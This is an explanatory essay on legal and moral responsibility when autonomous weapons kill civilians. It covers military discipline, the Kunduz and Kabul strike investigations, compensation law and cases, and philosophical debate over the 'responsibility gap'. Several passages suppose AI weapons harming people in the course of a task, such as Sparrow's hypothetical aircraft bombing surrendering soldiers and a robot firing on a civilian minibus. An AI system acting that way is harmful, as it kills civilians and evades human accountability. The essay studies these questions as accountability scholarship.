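If the robot's instructions ruled out roads with civilian traffic and the commander put it on one anyway, that could be dereliction, even if the commander had never heard of the tests. If the commander knew about the mistakes and ignored them, prosecutors could consider involuntary manslaughter. The sergeant might be guilty of dereliction if he was asleep, but not if he had two seconds to respond and needed six to recognise the minibus.

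The official could be guilty of dereliction for signing without reading the test results, or for accepting a High risk that only the service's acquisition executive may accept. Accepting a properly assessed risk within one's authority is part of the job and is not an offence just because somebody later dies. If the official is a civilian, military law normally does not apply, and the likely penalty is dismissal.

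The developer is also a civilian and cannot be relieved of command, but may be fired for a bad design choice. If the developer knowingly gave the government false test results, federal prosecutors could bring a charge of making false statements. This would be much easier to prove than a war crime because prosecutors would not need to show any intention to hurt civilians.

For a war crime, Spadaro would also require that the developer had the necessary intent, that the law of war applied, and that there were links between the developer's work, the armed conflict and the crime. An engineer who trained the software in peacetime, with no particular war in mind, is therefore an unlikely defendant.

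American prosecutors have charged a pilot over a mistaken air strike before. In 2002 Major Harry Schmidt of the US Air Force bombed Canadian soldiers training in Afghanistan, killing four, after a controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force charged him with involuntary manslaughter and dereliction but later dropped the court-martial. In 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction, reprimanded him and docked his pay by about $5,700.

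Removal from command can be much quicker. In February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a cargo ship near the Suez Canal, and the Navy relieved its captain the same month (Moran, 2025, *Following crash, USS Truman commander relieved of his duties*). In 2026 the Navy relieved the commander of the destroyer USS Truxtun within weeks of a collision with a supply ship (Task & Purpose, 2026). In both cases it cited a loss of confidence, which did not require proof of a crime.

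A reprimand can effectively end a military career, according to the Associated Press' *About 16 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack* (2016), though it may sound trivial after several deaths. The effect depends on the person's rank and the severity of the reprimand. For the victims' families, the larger problem may be that a reprimand seldom brings a public trial or a public explanation of what the recipient did.

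### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, a crewed aircraft with heavy guns, fired on a hospital run by the charity Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 staff, 24 patients and four caretakers (Stars and Stripes, *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan*, 2016). The crew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away.

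General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, had three generals from outside the country investigate the airstrike. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), they interviewed more than 65 witnesses and blamed human errors, made worse by faulty procedures and equipment, with fatigue also contributing. Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But nobody involved knew the building was a hospital, and the investigation did not find a war crime.

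The investigators identified 16 people for possible punishment. Campbell dealt with 12 of them. He sent the cases of five people who had returned to the United States to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command. One officer was in both groups because Campbell had already removed them from command. The penalties included reprimands, formal counselling and retraining. Votel also ordered boards to decide whether three of the aircrew were still qualified to fly. Stars and Stripes reported that a general was among those punished and lost his command. RFE/RL reported that nobody faced a court-martial.

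Votel, who headed Central Command by the time it published the findings, said the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. His statement fits the ICC's approach but leaves out the argument that recklessness can be enough. Central Command's summary rules out knowledge and intent but does not address recklessness. The Intercept's *Pentagon denies war crimes allegations in Kunduz hospital killings* (2016) quotes the opposing claim that "a war crime has been committed", but proving a war crime requires evidence of the required state of mind as well as evidence that someone fired on a protected hospital.

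### The Kabul family

The Reaper strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, including seven children. Three days earlier, a bombing had killed 13 American service members at the airport. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* reports that a team in Qatar studied video for eight hours and came to believe that Ahmadi was planning another attack.

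General Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, and found no violation of law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his explanation that "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" caused the strike. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The general called the strike "an honest mistake", according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

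Said left discipline to senior commanders. The heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command reviewed his findings and recommended no punishment, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reported that nobody would face disciplinary action. John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesperson, said there was not "a strong enough case" for personal accountability (Inquirer's *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021)).

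Kirby also said that negligence had not caused the strike, which went further than Said's public finding, since that ruled out only criminal negligence. Ordinary carelessness can justify a reprimand, and sometimes a charge of dereliction. The decision depended partly on the head of Central Command, whose team in Qatar had made the mistake. Since the full report is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether he was too lenient. Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the outcome as part of a repeated failure to respond to civilian harm.

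No international prosecution followed either. Afghanistan is a member of the ICC, so the court could have examined the strike. But in September 2021 its prosecutor prioritized crimes by the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State over alleged American crimes.

### How far these cases apply to robots

People chose the target in both strikes, and the weapons hit what their crews aimed at. The cases are still relevant to a dispute over whether autonomous weapons create a new gap in accountability. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics exaggerate the gap and should compare a robot's mistakes with human ones. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, stresses how hard it is to attribute war crimes to people who have little or no control over a weapon's targeting.

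The strikes in Kunduz and Kabul support part of Heller's case. They killed 52 people and led to no trials, so it would not be unusual if a robot's mistake led to none either, and using a human crew instead would not guarantee that anyone went to prison.

But because people made the mistake at Kunduz, the army was able to identify 16 individuals, establish that some had broken rules, and retrain or remove them. If the robot misidentifies a minibus, retraining the sergeant will not improve the software. Investigators could ask the team in Qatar why they had believed Ahmadi was dangerous, but would have to reconstruct the robot's classification from its data and software.

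The two cases show little about how a known risk affects who can be punished. Nothing in the public findings suggests that anyone had calculated beforehand how often the crews would mistake a hospital for an insurgent base or an aid worker for a bomber. With the robot, an official had accepted a measured error rate in writing. That document would be useful evidence against a commander who had read and ignored it, but much weaker evidence against the official, who had accepted the risk openly and had no say in where the commander sent the robot.

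## Who compensates the victims?

If a robot kills a family in a minibus, their relatives can seek money from the state that sent it or the company that built it. Under international law, the state owes compensation only if it broke the law, and usually only another state can demand it. American law blocks most claims against the government over combat and gives manufacturers a defence that depends largely on what the government told them to build. In practice, the relatives are most likely to get a small voluntary payment, if they get anything.

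### What the state owes

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in a war. This rule is in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, and in Article 91 of Additional Protocol I. As Crootof points out in *War Torts*, a state is therefore responsible for the actions of a robot it fields, whether lawyers consider the robot more like a weapon or a soldier.

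The state has a duty to pay only if the act also breached an international obligation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set this out in 2001. A state that commits a breach must make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying for the damage it cannot undo, and, where money is not enough, acknowledging the wrong or apologising.

The minibus shooting may not be a breach. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. When Britain joined the protocol, it formally stated that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the robot had passed realistic tests and the commander had good reason to expect only military traffic, many military lawyers would call the shooting a reasonable mistake for which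 the state owes nothing. Others argue that the ban on attacking civilians has no exception for mistakes, since a state can breach an obligation without anyone being at fault. No international court has settled this for an autonomous weapon.

The law is clearer if the robot correctly fires on a troop carrier and the blast kills a family driving behind it. If the expected harm was not excessive, the attack was lawful and the state owes nothing. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof describes this as an accountability gap built into the law of war, because nobody is liable for unintended harm from a lawful attack, however many civilians suffer.

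If the war itself is illegal, the state that started it can be liable even for harm from attacks that follow the law of war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council held it liable for all direct losses, and a UN commission paid out $52.4 billion, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue. By the same reasoning, the relatives of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia would not need to prove that the drone's software or the people who sent the drone caused a violation of the law of war, because Russia's invasion was already a breach of international law.

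### Why relatives cannot collect it themselves

Normally, one state owes compensation to another, so the relatives' government has to make the claim. It may trade the claim away in negotiations or never raise it, especially if the attacker is an ally. It can go to the International Court of Justice only if the other state has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

Relatives could sue in their own country, but foreign states are generally immune there. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italians sue over Nazi war crimes. Since 2022 Ukrainian courts have refused to recognise Russia's immunity, but claimants are unlikely to be paid unless somebody finds Russian property to seize.

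States sometimes set up a special body to compensate victims of war. In December 2025, more than 30 states signed a convention to create a claims commission for Ukraine. Crootof (2023) points out in *Implementing War Torts* that such bodies have limited jurisdiction and help particular, politically popular groups. For example, a family in Somalia whose house an American drone hit by mistake has no such commission to apply to.

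### Suing the United States

Nobody can sue the US government unless Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 generally allows suits over carelessness by federal employees, so someone can sue if an Army driver hits their car in Texas. But the act excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in time of war, arise in foreign countries, or concern decisions that involve policy discretion, such as which robot to buy. Any one of these exclusions could defeat the relatives' suit. American troops can't sue over injuries connected with their service either. If a robot lurches and kills a soldier who is reloading it, the family receives a $100,000 death gratuity and other benefits but can't sue the Army.

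The Foreign Claims Act of 1942 lets military commissions pay people in other countries for harm that American forces cause, normally up to $100,000. It excludes harm resulting from combat, except that a commission may pay when an aircraft has an accident or malfunction while preparing for, going to or returning from a combat mission. A family could therefore receive compensation if an armed drone lost power on its way home and fell on their house, but not if the same drone had targeted and struck the house. The exception does not mention ground robots.

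Crootof cites evidence that claims commissioners often find ways around the exclusions when they think a payment serves American interests, but the relatives have no right to these payments.

Allied countries have a better arrangement for accidents in peacetime. Under a NATO agreement, a Polish farmer injured by an American robot during an exercise can claim compensation from his own government. If the Americans alone were responsible, the United States then covers 75 percent of the award.

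In Britain people can sue the Ministry of Defence, though the doctrine of combat immunity protects decisions made in battle. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that the doctrine did not automatically bar claims about equipment and training decisions made beforehand. Some of the claims arose after one British tank fired on another in Iraq. These claimants argued that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment. A British soldier whom a British robot mistook for the enemy could try the same argument.

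### Condolence payments

When no claim is possible, American commanders can sometimes offer a condolence payment without admitting fault. According to a press report that Crootof cites, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and the families of the dead in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Congress later authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments, but the Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2020 listed none from that fund.

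The amounts vary enormously.

| Incident | Payment |
|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured |
| House in Mosul, 2015, where a Dutch air strike killed four members of Basim Razzo's family | The United States offered $15,000, which he refused; the Netherlands later paid him, reportedly, about €1 million |
| CIA drone strike that killed Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker, in 2015 | The United States paid his family about €1.2 million |

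The Americans supplied the faulty intelligence for the Mosul strike, and the Dutch dropped the bombs. Razzo lost the same four relatives in either case, so the difference in payment must come from the governments' policies rather than the harm. Lo Porto's family had the Italian government's support. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon promised condolence payments to Zemari Ahmadi's relatives but did not state an amount.

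These payments let a commander cover a funeral within weeks, without waiting for anyone to work out why the robot fired. But the commander has to know who died and be able to reach the family, which is difficult when the only Americans involved were watching a screen on another continent.

### The helicopter hatch

A robot's manufacturer does not share the government's immunity, so a victim's relatives may try suing it instead. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during training. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the builder, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward, against the water pressure, and that other equipment blocked its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned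 the award.

The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold. The government must have approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment must have conformed to them, and the manufacturer must have warned the government of any dangers known to the manufacturer but not to the government. The justices sent the case back because it was unclear whether the appeals court had left the facts to a jury, as it should have.

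Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had protected the government from lawsuits over such choices. If courts held contractors liable instead, the contractors would raise their prices and the government would pay anyway. The duty to warn exists because a manufacturer could otherwise protect its contract by hiding a danger. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the government's approval might come from an official who never noticed the defect.

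The defence does not cover a stock helicopter that the government orders by model number, so it probably would not protect the maker of an ordinary commercial quadcopter. Scalia also gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction, the manufacturer could still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

### The airliner

On 3 July 1988, six days after that ruling, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in Iranian waters. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air defence system. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children.

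Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner, but the Navy's investigation found that the system had worked properly. It found that Aegis had shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A sailor had probably picked up the identification signal of a military aircraft at the airport. The Navy had an interest in defending an expensive new system, but the recorded data supported its account.

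Relatives sued the United States for the crew's negligence, and several companies for defects in the design of Aegis. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992), but rejected the argument that courts should stay out of military matters altogether. The judges noted that the Supreme Court had ruled in 1900 on the wartime seizure of fishing boats, and that awarding damages does not require a judge to direct operations.

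But the judges held that the exception for combatant activities barred the claim against the government. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the executive had deliberately sent forces into significant hostilities, and the court counted that as a time of war. The exception applied even though the crew had hit the wrong target. The judges reasoned that Congress did not want the fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. They also thought it would make little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when so many others who suffer in war receive nothing.

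The manufacturers won for a related reason. American forces owed no duty of care to the people they fired on, and a suit against the companies would have imposed that duty indirectly. This is the weaker part of the decision, because an engineer designing a display years before a battle has time to be careful, and the Navy would surely want that care.

The families eventually got money through the slower route of a legal claim between states. In 1989 the Islamic Republic of Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace. The United States settled in 1996 for $61.8 million without admitting fault. The money was for the families of the 248 Iranians among the dead, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others.

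### What changed in 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) removed some of this protection for manufacturers. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had failed to supervise the man as its contract required.

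A lower court dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combatant activities, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the exception for combatant activities does not itself cover contractors, and that the Boyle defence protects a contractor only for doing what the government directed. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that Fluor would blame the military at trial, leaving a jury to judge wartime decisions.

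The case was about supervising workers, not designing weapons, and it did not expressly overrule the Ninth Circuit. It still weakens the idea that companies are protected from lawsuits whenever their products are used on a battlefield. The relatives now have a much better chance of suing the maker of the minibus robot if it ran software that the Army had never approved, though they would probably lose if the Army had specified the exact rule that made it fire.

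Liability is hardest to settle when the robot uses a neural network. The Army might require the network to make no more than one mistake in 50 and leave the training to the developer. The developer would argue that the Army knowingly accepted those mistakes. The relatives would compare the robot to the air conditioner, since the Army specified a result but not how to achieve it. The relatives have the better argument if a known and affordable change would have prevented the shooting, but to prove that, they would need test records that the company or the Army might keep secret. The government can also agree in advance to cover a contractor's liability for unusually hazardous work, so taxpayers may pay even if the company loses.

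### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In 2016 Crootof proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody had acted carelessly. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. Her *War Torts* of 2022 would have states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts too, whatever the weapon. Under the 2016 proposal, the relatives might get nothing if the shooting was a lawful mistake.

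Crootof argues for liability without fault mainly because it would be nearly impossible to prove which of the many people behind an autonomous weapon had been careless. Such liability would also give states a reason to use the weapons less. Suppose an army's robots kill four civilians a year despite every reasonable precaution. The army would owe nothing if it had to pay only for carelessness, but $1 million a year if it had to pay $250,000 for every death, roughly the average for the Iranians on Flight 655. It might then withdraw the robots from roads where a few soldiers at a checkpoint would be enough.

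She also thinks states might accept a duty to pay if it did not label them criminals. The United States offered compensation for Flight 655 within days but rejected accusations of a massacre.

Cost is an obvious objection. At $250,000 per death, compensation for the 52 people killed in Kunduz and Kabul would have come to $13 million, less than half the price of a Reaper. Compensation for a long war in cities would cost billions, and property claims could far exceed those for deaths. The reply is that these losses occur anyway and the victims now bear them. This is a good moral argument, but it will not persuade a finance ministry to sign a treaty.

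Compensation could also create bad incentives. If states had to pay only for mistakes by autonomous weapons, they might choose other weapons that kill more civilians. Say a robot kills two civilians in every 100 strikes and a crewed aircraft kills three. At $250,000 per death, compensation would add an average of $5,000 to the cost of each robot strike and nothing to the cost of each aircraft strike. Covering every weapon, as the 2022 version does, would remove this problem. A rich state might also treat the payments as permission to kill civilians, but Crootof would keep criminal punishment for deliberate and reckless attacks. Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that the treasury would pay, not the commander who decides to strike. Taking the money from the budget of the service that used the robot would help, but it would also give that service a reason to deny that the dead were civilians.

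Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. States would have to agree to it, and Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have come into force. States have accepted liability without fault before, though. A 1972 treaty makes them liable for damage that their space objects cause on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Canada's claim had the backing of a determined government that held the debris, and few victims of a drone strike will have such backing.

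Congress could start without a treaty by extending the Foreign Claims Act's exception for aircraft malfunctions to ground robots, and to malfunctions during an attack. The relatives would then have a claim if the robot had misread the minibus because of a fault. The Army would have to tell them about the fault, because they could hardly discover it on their own.

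## Can a robot do wrong with no one responsible?

The relatives of the family in the minibus could win compensation and still not know whom to blame. Some philosophers think that sometimes even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. They call this a responsibility gap. Their concern is moral blame, so it goes beyond the legal rules on command responsibility.

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, writing about machines that learn. Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. Their combined argument is roughly as follows.

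1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. Some machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their users can predict or control.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold the makers or users responsible for some of what these machines do.
4. The machines cannot be responsible either.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the deaths they cause.
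6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.
7. It is therefore wrong to fight with these machines.

For Matthias, control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. Instructions normally give the user this control by explaining what a product will do. The user is responsible if a candle burns down a house during ordinary use, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

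Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody in the building told it to do so either. A machine that learns by trial and error will make some errors however well it is designed. Matthias wants to change morals and law rather than ban such machines, because he thinks society can no longer manage without them.

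A drone whose software stays fixed during a mission is more predictable than this lift. Engineers can measure how often it mistakes minibuses for troop carriers, even though nobody could have predicted that it would fire on this particular minibus. Matthias thought such statistics didn't help assign responsibility because they can't rule out a particular error, but several of his critics think the statistics are what make somebody responsible.

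### Why Sparrow rejects every candidate

Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has identified them correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless, but Sparrow points out that they may not have been. Perhaps they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, and the army used it anyway. An aircraft that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

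The commander seems a better candidate, since officers are responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons but thinks it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what it does without determining it. In his view, blaming the officer who sent the machine becomes less fair as the machine becomes more independent.

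The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the problem with punishing it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. An army could lock the aircraft in a hangar or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the culprit suffer, and that the suffering must be real enough that we would owe the machine something if it turned out to be innocent. No robot comes close to being able to suffer like this. If one ever could, its death would matter as much as a soldier's, and there would be no point in sending it to die in a soldier's place.

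Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make decisions that adults do not fully control but understand those decisions too poorly to deserve punishment. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this middle ground as incoherent for a machine. It argues that if the machine makes genuine decisions, it should be responsible for them, and if it does not, the decisions belong to people.

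Sparrow's aircraft is also far more sophisticated than anything in service. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, uses a more realistic example, in which the drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. The robot made the same kind of mistake with the minibus.

### Is taking the risk enough?

Himmelreich agrees that responsibility requires control, but argues that a commander controls the risk even without controlling the particular strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not decide whether it bombs one particular truck, but no truck is in danger from the drone unless the commander sends it out. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who switches on a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer cannot choose which captive dies but is obviously responsible for the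 death.

The comparison makes the commander's case look easier than it is. The killer knows that somebody will die and wants it to happen, whereas the drone might not hurt anyone it shouldn't. The commander controls, in Himmelreich's words, whether "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", which is little more than whether the drone takes off. A careful commander and a reckless one have the same control over that, so to tell them apart we need to ask what each knew about the danger.

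Himmelreich also separates being answerable from being blameworthy. He describes the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The rescue fails, and the climber and one ranger die. The head of the team has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one. Likewise, the commander who put the robot on the road owes the minibus family an explanation, whatever the tests had shown. This is the most convincing part of his reply, because it gives the relatives somebody to question even if perhaps nobody is to blame.

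His argument applies only if the commander could have chosen not to send the robot. If headquarters ordered its use and left the commander no alternative, the relatives should put their questions to headquarters.

### Agreeing on the mistakes beforehand

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa and armed them. The children made some choices of their own, but that does not excuse Kony. Someone who lets a learner driver drive alone is also responsible if the learner crashes. By the same reasoning, a general who sends out a robot that is not quite competent to choose targets is responsible for what it does.

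They treat ordinary malfunctions as an engineering problem. Officials decide how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If someone drives a seven-ton truck onto a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If a flood expected only once in 300 years destroys the bridge, nobody may be to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used money needed elsewhere.

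Regulators would set the acceptable rate of mistakes for a robot, manufacturers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the stated limits. Simpson and Müller admit that some civilian deaths would still be nobody's fault, but they defend this smaller gap in responsibility. Somebody may still owe compensation for those deaths, as a drug company may for a rare side effect of a worthwhile medicine.

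They set two conditions for using such robots. Civilians must face less risk of being wrongly killed than they would from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill three civilians in every 100 attacks and robots kill two. The robots meet the first condition, but they fail the second if engineers could feasibly reduce the number to one. They would also fail the first if the army, no longer worried about losing soldiers, made 300 attacks instead of 100, because six civilians would die instead of three, even though fewer died per attack.

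The best objection to Simpson and Müller is that the army sets the standard for how many mistakes a robot may make. The army is protecting its own soldiers, and the civilians at risk are usually foreigners with no say. People who drive over a bridge, by contrast, usually live in the country that regulates it and can complain to its government. The standard also depends on honest counts of how many civilians robots and soldiers kill, and the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who would do the counting.

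Champagne and Tonkens make a different proposal in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of high standing would accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot did, which they call "blank check" responsibility. An American official who signs for a hazard, or a British duty holder, already does something similar on a smaller scale. Somebody would then have to explain a mistake and perhaps resign over it.

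But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty. Suppose a general signs for a robot that then kills a family because of a fault no test could have found. Imprisoning the general would be as unfair as punishing Sparrow's commander, even though the general volunteered. The proposal works much better for resignations and apologies than for criminal punishment.

### Can we blame the army?

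An institution can be responsible even when no individual in it deserves much blame. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that an organised group can be responsible because it can form judgements and act on them. An army can explain what it did, apologise and change its rules. Schulzke makes a related argument in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, that the chain of command already spreads responsibility among people at different levels and that Sparrow was therefore wrong to look for it in one of three places.

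Blaming an institution often leaves people dissatisfied. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points to the 2008 financial crisis, after which many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks fined. An army can't go to prison, and taxpayers would pay its fines. Blaming the army can also protect an officer who ignored test results.

Robots may only add to an old problem. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The attack on the Kunduz hospital is an example, since no single person caused the whole disaster. If robots raise the same problem, the remedy is better records and clearer duties, and there is no special reason to ban them.

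Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that even if everyone does good work, a robot controlled by a neural network may still fire on the minibus. Investigators with perfect records could then find no one who had done anything wrong. Danaher adds that because large teams build these machines, each member's share of any blame may be too small to match the harm.

A robot can do wrong with no one responsible, but probably less often than Sparrow feared. People chose the training images, decided which tests were realistic enough, and picked the road. In the minibus case, if tests had shown one mistake in 50, investigators would have plenty of human decisions to criticise. If the robot had instead passed every realistic test and the commander had been careful, no one would be responsible.

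### Does somebody have to be responsible?

Sparrow argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. He allows for occasional accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. His conclusion does not follow if someone is blameworthy or answerable for most robot killings, even if nobody is for a few of them.

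Simpson and Müller think a fair distribution of risk matters more than having someone to blame for every death. If villagers could choose between soldiers who wrongly kill three people in every 100 attacks and robots that wrongly kill two, most would surely choose the robots, even if nobody would answer for those two deaths. Sparrow could fairly reply that the number may not stay at two if nobody faces consequences when it rises.

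More recently, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argued in "The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI" (*Ethics & International Affairs*) that years of scholarship have not closed the responsibility gap. She thinks work on "responsible AI" has concentrated on legal compliance, although lawful acts can be unethical. For her, responsibility is a relationship in which one person answers to another, and it requires seeing the people on the receiving end as human beings, not data points. She would first ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

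Her view fits the minibus case well. A certificate that the robot had passed its legal review would not answer the relatives' question. But legal checks prevent deaths, and an army that spent less time on them to reflect on its ethics might well kill more people.

Believing too readily in a responsibility gap can be dangerous, because an officer who has read that nobody is responsible for an autonomous weapon has an excuse not to ask about its error rate. Filler considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Castro, 2026) describes a "moral buffer" between people and what their weapons do.

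### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs that blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is usually the person nearest the accident and has only limited control over it.

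One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the criticism fell on the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. But a light on the control panel had misled them. It showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, and the valve was stuck open.

A responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, can lead to a moral crumple zone, where somebody takes more blame than is fair and people who had more control take less. An institution that cannot explain why its robot killed a family may find it convenient to ask why the sergeant didn't press the button. If he had too little time to recognise the minibus, he could not have prevented the shooting and was there to take the blame.

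A fatal crash in Arizona shows how hard it can be to separate fair blame from unfair blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software kept reclassifying her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez had failed in her duty to watch the road, but it is still striking that only she faced criminal charges.

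Military investigations have not always blamed the nearest person. The British board looked well beyond the Patriot crew to explain the loss of the Tornado, and a general was among those punished after Kunduz. An investigator can check for a crumple zone by comparing the blame each person receives with the time, information and authority they had.

### Whom do people blame?

Several experiments suggest that ordinary people will blame a machine, though few philosophers think they should. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a case based on Sparrow's example of surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it, so public anger may not be enough to keep commanders careful.

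People blame a robot much more when it acts independently. In a 2021 study, Douglas Gillan and two colleagues asked people to divide blame for failures by teams of humans and robots. Participants gave a robot with no autonomy almost as little blame as they gave the surroundings, such as bad conditions, but they gave an autonomous robot almost as much blame as they gave the human. Danaher cites a 2006 experiment with a delivery robot that had a similar result, and it also found that people blamed the robot less if it explained what it was doing.

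But people may still favour the machine when it and a human both make mistakes. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants cases in which a human and a computer shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants put more of the blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the computer less than they otherwise would have. This is close to what Elish described and to what happened in Tempe.

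In three surveys, Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) asked people about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or another AI system that had to decide whether to bomb a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Many participants, including about half of those asked about the drone, would not judge the machines morally. Of the rest, more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. Participants also blamed humans and machines differently. The researchers' explanation was that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command whose approval can justify the strike, and are less inclined to see a machine that way.

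In two studies with 3,559 participants in total, Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) found that participants wanted automated systems punished for causing harm. Yet they did not think the systems had mental states, and they did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or deliver what was deserved.

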